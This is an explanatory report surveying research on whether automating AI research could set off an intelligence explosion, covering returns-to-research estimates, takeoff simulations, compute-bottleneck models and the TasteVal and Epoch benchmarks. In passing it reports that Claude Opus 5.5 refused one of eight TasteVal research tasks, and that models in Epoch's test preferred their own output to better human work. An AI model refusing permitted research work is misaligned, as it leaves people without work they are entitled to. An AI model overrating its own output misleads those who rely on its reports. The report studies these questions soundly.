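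The fifth row of the table raises the possibility that some improvements across the historical record worked only because models were getting larger. If so, those improvements are weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

A widely used estimate is that language-modelling algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, because the largest training runs also tended to use the newest methods. Efficiency would then still have doubled each year, but the logarithm of the growth rate, on which r depends, would be 23 per cent lower. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.92, and AI research would slow down instead of speeding up.

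Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. They concluded that pretraining algorithms had improved by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Over ten years, these rates compound to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold.

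This is the reverse of what happened with Muon, whose advantage shrank as models grew. Both results are reasons to trust small experiments less, since a search that tests candidates on miniature models may keep methods that stop helping at full size and discard ones that only help there. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements can save less in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Two changes that each make training 1.5 times as fast may give less than a 2.25-fold speedup together, so multiplying the announced gains of individual discoveries can overstate progress.

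Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 achieves nothing until T also grows. If real progress were like this, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries.

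The same evidence may instead reflect what researchers had reason to look for. Companies have been increasing their computing power quickly, so researchers have had good reason to seek methods that work at large scale and little reason to seek ones that make better use of small training runs. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different improvements and find them. The record doesn't settle this, because it includes no long period in which the leading companies' computing power stayed flat.

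Some progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms, and the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it did. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text may give a one-time boost, while AI could keep producing material for later stages of training, such as new reinforcement-learning environments.

### How fast and how far progress could go

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI fully automates AI research. They defined this as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three quantities drive the results:

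- **The initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** The median r is 1.2 at the start.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Training efficiency can still improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten.

If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress accelerates while r is above 1, so if the limit is 11 powers of ten away, progress accelerates for a little under two of them and then slows down.

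Progress also speeds up or slows down more gradually in the simulation than in the basic model. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and they need computing power for experiments, so Davidson and Houlden assumed that doubling AI labour raises the pace of progress by only 23 per cent. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times in the basic model.

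They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They measured the results in years of recent AI progress, attributing half of that progress to software and half to computing power. Since the simulation holds computing power fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires software to advance at 6 times its recent pace. The table compares their results with a much simpler calculation of the chance that the initial speed-up would be large enough if it stayed constant and software had no limits.

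| Outcome | Speed-up needed | Chance from the initial speed-up alone | Chance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

Feedback hardly changes the odds of rapid progress over a full year, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down or reaches a limit. The simulation's best-known results therefore depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Feedback matters more for short bursts. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and without it, no initial speed-up in the assumed range could produce ten years of progress in that time.

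Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. Including the time needed to train each new model made little difference, since developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run. Modelling a gradual move from today's AI to full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32 per cent, mostly because this version used a higher r and more distant limits.

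#### How much rests on guesswork

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times for overall progress. A simple growth formula gave a speed-up of 15 times for software.

Estimates of the distance to the limits rest on even less evidence. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ calculations, and compared this with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. That suggests AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. To estimate how much further it could improve, they listed ways to surpass human learning and guessed how much each would help. Better-quality data, for example, might make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient.

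Critics object that the formal model makes guesses look like measurements. No known law rules out a gain of 3,000 times from better data, and the assumed limit largely determines how far a simulated explosion can go. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge most of this, calling the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and writing that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". In its defence, the model has only a few inputs, and anyone who disagrees with them can change them in an online version. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its percentages.

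### Agents that can reach only some discoveries

In Forethought's model, AI systems can do all the research that people can, and better software simply allows more of them to run. Today's agents contribute to research without being able to replace researchers. Cunningham and Shetty designed the apple-picking model for this situation. The full version adds people, who work more slowly than agents but can reach every apple. If agents can reach only the share λ, the share left on the tree is

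λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. (These rates are unrelated to the returns to research, r.)

Suppose agents can reach 30 per cent of the possible improvements to a training program and search ten times as fast as people for the same money. If r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 for each million dollars, the model gives these shares of all improvements found:

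| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $3.4 million | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| $10 million | 30% | 63% | 67% |

Agents start faster, but people catch up at about $3.4 million. METR's expenditure horizon for the nanoGPT speedrun measures this crossing point. The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar would achieve more if spent on people. That happens when spending on agents reaches

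(1/r_A) ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln(0.27/0.07) ≈ 1.35

or $1.35 million. All further money should go to people.

After the agents have finished, people make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Each million dollars they spend still removes about a tenth of what remains. The agents therefore produce a single jump, whereas in most other models better AI permanently speeds up research. The next jump comes when a new AI model can get further than the last one.

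To describe self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let an agent's reach grow with the number of apples picked so far. Progress sustains itself without people if

f(λ) × β > 1

where f(λ) is how densely apples grow just at the agent's reach, and β is how much the reach rises for each unit of apples picked. Say the agent's reach rises by 0.01, and β is 0.6. If apples are twice as dense there as on the average part of the tree, the agent picks another 2 per cent of them, and its reach rises by a further 0.012. Each step is then larger than the last. If the density is only average, the next step is 0.006, the one after that 0.0036, and the whole process adds just 0.025 before it stops.

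Nobody has measured how common undiscovered improvements are, and this probably differs between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to have few easy-to-find improvements, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Prompts and harnesses probably have more, since agents can test ideas for them cheaply. AIDE²'s success in rewriting a research agent fits that expectation.

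The model leaves out several things that would make progress smoother. People work faster with AI help, their discoveries can open up new improvements for agents to find, and companies release new AI models every few months, so a better agent may soon replace one that has stalled. The newest agents also keep finding improvements for longer, as Claude Fable 5 did on the speedrun.

### The least-known link

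Cunningham and colleagues look for the condition under which AI progress would accelerate without more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

1. The returns to research. They take this to be 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year.
2. The increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
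3. The gain in ECI when algorithms improve. This is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling.

With the first and third numbers fixed at 1 and 6.5, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the old model with the new one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. The equivalent requirement in the basic model is that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency at least doubles research effort. Eth and Davidson assumed it would, because in their model AI already does all the research.

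Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the company's survey, each point raised productivity by 9 per cent. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5, too little for progress to keep accelerating by itself. If their productivity only doubled in reality, each point raised it by about 4 per cent.

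The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that counts every stage of building a model puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The paper's conclusion that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun could therefore change if it used another of the estimates it cites.

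The second number is the least certain of the three. To measure it directly, researchers would have to test how much a slightly better model speeds up a whole research programme. So far they have mostly measured single tasks or asked for opinions. The number is also probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models.

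An indirect method multiplies two quantities: the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, and a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. In older data, the second quantity is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the product reaches the 15 per cent threshold only if about half of all research spending goes on running AI models. No laboratory has published that share. OpenAI has disclosed only that the fraction of its research computing used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the starting level.

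To fill these gaps, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running models. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

#### Short bursts and wider feedback

The three numbers could change over time, so an acceleration could start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could happen if AI improved only some of the steps in training, because the other steps would limit the total gain (Amdahl's law).

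An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at improving algorithms, where tests give quick results, but not improving as much at other valuable work. The feedback loop requires only that first skill, so algorithms could advance quickly while the economy changed slowly. The gains could instead be broad if a system built to optimise benchmarks discovered a much more efficient way of learning that helped with everything else.

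AI progress also feeds back through the economy, because more capable AI earns money that pays for chips, data and research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added these effects to a model in which progress in one research sector can speed up progress in others. When they fully automated software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, growth became infinite within six years. In practice, this means growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. So even if software feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own, it could contribute to a broader one.

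In a research note on the Cunningham paper, METR lists many reasons why an acceleration might not last, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It therefore does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What researchers expect

Predictions of an extremely fast takeoff are older than today's language models. Davidson and Houlden recount that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion could last anywhere from years to seconds, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered days or weeks plausible in 2014. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, is slower but still at the fast end of the Forethought range. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of anything faster than that scenario's central forecast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that software feedback alone could improve algorithmic efficiency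 more than tenfold.

Concern about automated AI research now extends well beyond a few theorists. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of the co-authors, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help, though that forecast does not cover whether AI research would accelerate.

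Forecasters had been more cautious about speed. In August 2025, METR asked them how likely it was that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups answered before most of the progress described in the last three sections.

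#### Doubts about compounding

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) describes Severin Field's interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. They agreed that AI can help improve AI but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Yet 16 of the 25 expressed some doubt about such positive feedback at some point in the interview.

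Their most common reason was that general intelligence may require a breakthrough that gradual improvement will not produce. Some thought AI still lacked memory, creativity or research taste, and others thought it could not reliably tell true hypotheses from false ones. Training may not fix this, because there are few examples of ideas that changed a field, and even experienced scientists often take years to recognise one. The searches in this report give some support to that view, since they have been much better at improving and combining known methods than at inventing new ones. But people set all of the first 20 speedrun records, and Muon was the only new idea among them, so a great deal of ordinary human progress does not need breakthroughs.

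Those who expected compounding pointed to steady trends, such as growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and to the many times AI had overcome sceptics' objections. Researchers at companies tended to expect it more than academics did. Interviewees suggested this was because company researchers see unreleased progress first-hand, because believers are more likely to join AI companies, and because companies have a financial interest in hype. The first reason would make company researchers' opinions better evidence, and the other two would make them worse.

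The interviews covered only 25 people, so the counts do not represent the field. The counts may also be out of date, because AI has since passed some of the milestones that interviewees named as warning signs, including top scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Despite doubts about compounding, 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

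#### Institutions as the limit

Others accept that AI may advance quickly but expect its effects to arrive more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and argue that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast society changes. They treat the prospects for recursive self-improvement as a question that needs evidence, and have founded a research organisation to study it along with the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and their effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two of them earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent agents.

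This argument applies more strongly to the rest of the economy than to AI laboratories. A hospital may take years to change its procedures and satisfy regulators before it can use a new system widely, but a laboratory can give its researchers a new model the day training finishes.

Institutions can also slow AI research itself, particularly if it keeps needing more chips. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

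## Whether computing power for experiments would cap the speed

Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but testing their ideas also takes computing power. If the supply of chips stays fixed, AI research might therefore have a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers work on it. Estimates of that maximum range from about today's speed to no limit. A benchmark from October 2026 suggests that the best model now gets better results than human experts from the same computing power, at least when it can see how well each attempt scores.

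### The objection

Researchers rarely know whether a change to a loss function or an optimiser will help until they train a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 tests a day and employs 100 researchers, who each run one a day. If it replaces them with 10,000 equally good automated researchers, each can run a test only once every 100 days. They can use the time between tests to choose better ones and check their code, but the laboratory still runs 100 tests a day. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more tests, so progress on a fixed supply of chips would eventually slow.

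### A formula for the ceiling

Tom Davidson gives the objection a mathematical form in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The symbols have these meanings here:

- Y is the pace of software progress, where 1 is today's pace.
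- K is the computing power available for experiments, where 1 is today's amount.
- L is the amount of research labour, from people and AI together, where 1 is today's amount.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power.
- ρ, which is at most 1, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other.

If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. σ is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

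With equal weights (α = 0.5), fixed computing power (K = 1) and ρ = −0.2, ten times the labour gives L^ρ = 10^−0.2 ≈ 0.63. Averaging this with K^ρ = 1 gives 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives a pace of 2.8. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the average falls to 0.5, so the pace approaches 0.5^−5 = 32 but never exceeds it.

The same calculation for other values of ρ gives these speeds relative to today:

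| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

The value of ρ makes little difference for the first tenfold increase in labour, but a very large one after that. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so doubling the chips would double the ceiling.

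Researchers at Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that with inputs this complementary, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson knew of other economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which imply a maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

### Davidson's reply

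Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

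Estimates over longer periods give values of ρ closer to zero. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has fewer such ways to use extra staff.

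For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Davidson bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers and accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

A stronger argument is that research needs experiments rather than the chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase both inputs in the formula, and doubling both doubles the pace for any value of ρ.

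A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period. This is good evidence that progress does not depend strictly on the number of near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that it could continue on a fixed supply of chips, because laboratories were adding researchers and chips throughout.

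Some improvements, such as better harnesses, need few large experiments. If one route to better AI runs short of computing power, researchers can switch to another. Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter mainly in the later stages of an acceleration. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

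### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If a company minimises its costs, the amount of computing power it uses per employee shows how easily one can replace the other:

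ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research computing power, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. Suppose p halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2.58, the company will use 2^2.58 ≈ 6 times as much computing power per employee, so its spending on computing power will triple relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much computing power per employee, and spending on it will fall by about 30 per cent relative to wages.

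The researchers estimated two versions of this model. One uses total research computing power. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its models.

| | Total computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, including doubts about the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
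| Range in alternative analyses | 0.89 to 2.77 | −0.77 to 0.13 |
| Effect of adding labour alone | No ceiling | Almost none |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The estimates conflict because the two prices they use moved in opposite directions. Each unit of computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while each near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so much. Over the same years, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. That growing share implies that computing power is a substitute for labour if its price is measured per unit, but a complement if the price is measured per experiment.

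The choice of model matters a lot for takeoff. If σ is above 1, research can keep accelerating as long as the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, research can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But if improvements did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could also eventually set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

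Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who do no research. The companies' research computing power is also unknown, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction stayed constant, its size would not affect the estimate based on total computing power. But the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong for that reason.

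The more optimistic estimate is also open to doubt. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if total computing power were the right measure. Another way of calculating the price of computing power lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

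#### Slower progress without a ceiling

Fixed computing power can prevent an acceleration even if it sets no maximum speed. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where ρ is 0 in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. In this model, 1 per cent more labour adds only about a third of a per cent to total research effort.

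That divides the returns to research by three, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, the level needed for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for the same problem, lowering the returns from 4 to 3 in the estimate described in the previous section. If they had divided by three and kept their other adjustments in proportion, their final figure would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

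### An experiment that would settle it

Historical data can't separate the effects of labour and computing power well, because laboratories increased both at once. A company could test them separately by randomly assigning research teams to receive extra labour, extra computing power, both, or neither. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to lower the cost. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials.

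A trial would have to vary labour over a wide range. With equal weights, ten times the labour and no extra chips would multiply progress by 4.6 if σ is 2.58, and would leave it unchanged if σ is zero. A trial could probably distinguish those two cases. But at the ends of Davidson's preferred range for ρ, −0.2 and 0, progress would be multiplied by 2.8 and 3.2, and noise could easily hide that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the multiples would be 6 and 10. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run that many agents.

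The closest trial so far varied the quality of the AI but not the amount of computing power. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Such a trial can measure the value of better AI labour, but this one doesn't show how much of that value would remain if chips were scarce.

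### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. People in the field call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into choosing worthwhile problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark sets the problem in advance and measures the other two skills.

#### How the test works

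TasteVal has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, pretraining language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret but published one they did not use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is to give a small model the lowest average loss across all nine. The pages contain 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text almost five times. The researcher has to find out whether doing so would lower the average loss.

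The model taking the test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back. This keeps good programming from being mistaken for good judgement. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100 chip, running one experiment at a time, and may last up to 120 hours overall. The model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a separate, hidden set.

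The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline.

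The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert takes 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

#### What it found

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out entirely made almost no difference. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

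Until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the final scores, measured against the expert's result, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can occur together because progress within an attempt usually slows down. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model whose score is always 11 per cent higher will reach 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. Near expert level, a small improvement in quality can look like a large gain in efficiency, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. The final scores are also noisy enough to hide a modest acceleration.

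If the result carried over to frontier research, replacing the best experts with Opus 5.5 would be like having 2.3 times as many chips. In the worked example with ρ = −0.2, that would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74. But the result may not carry over, because TasteVal measures how much sooner one chip can reach a result, while frontier laboratories run many experiments in parallel on thousands of chips.

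#### Thinking in place of testing

TasteVal also offers some direct evidence on whether labour can replace computing power. In one variation, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and decided which results would justify stopping early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

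A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that a score would be the same as last time and the minimum error set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of that gap by October 2030.

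#### What it would mean for the growth models

In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, better AI speeds up research only by making AI labour more productive. TasteVal suggests better AI also makes experiments more productive, by about 15 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, if AI did all the research, the two effects together would make progress self-sustaining for most plausible values of the other inputs.

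The result is much weaker if people remain involved. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI also allots about a third of spending to people. On that split, progress could sustain itself only if more than half of the remaining spending went to running AI researchers rather than experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these calculations as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

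### Whether TasteVal measures taste

One objection is that TasteVal measures only part of research taste, the skill of raising a known score. Someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes and has little noise. Frontier researchers often have to work out how to measure progress.

To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

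None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined published components, 20 per cent followed an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a component. The tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to invent something.

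Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested directly whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the published method's gain. This is an early result based on a single published method.

The models also had weaknesses that wasted experiments. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake a lucky score for a real improvement (the winner's curse).

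### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its employees' regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. These tasks have no automatic score, and staff judge the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65 per cent.

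In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

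TasteVal gives a different impression of how persistent models are. There, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5. Feedback may explain why TasteVal's results differ from those on Epoch's tasks. In TasteVal, a low score shows that the first attempt can be improved. In Epoch's tasks, the model must judge this itself, and it is unlikely to find room for improvement if it overrates its own work.

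The two tests are compatible, because models may already be better than experts at using computing power to raise a given score but still worse at deciding what to measure and which results matter. But Epoch's work is mostly analysis of AI, so its test is only indirect evidence of how well models would do at research on training AI.

### What small experiments can replace

The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Suppose a laboratory wants to choose among 1,000 ideas. Testing them all at full scale would take 1,000 frontier training runs. It could instead test all of them at a thousandth of full scale, the best 100 at a hundredth, the best 10 at a tenth, and the winner at full scale. Each stage would use as much computing power as one frontier run, so the whole search would use as much as four frontier runs.

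With little compute, a series of small tests can expose bugs, bad settings and ideas that fail at every size. For some changes, such as faster kernels, small tests are almost enough on their own.

But the first stage will discard any idea that helps only large models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. Keeping a method whose advantage shrinks with scale, as Muon's does, is an easier error to correct, because larger tests can catch it. Those tests still use computing power, and an effect that appears only late in a three-month training run takes months to observe, no matter how many researchers are available.

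In Whitfill and Wu's model, one number represents how much small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier model, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage speeds up research but does not remove the bottleneck, because the experiments needed to improve frontier models grow with the models. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments. TasteVal's prediction test does not measure this, because the models were predicting the results of other small experiments. A more relevant test would have them predict, from small runs alone, which methods will still work at full size.
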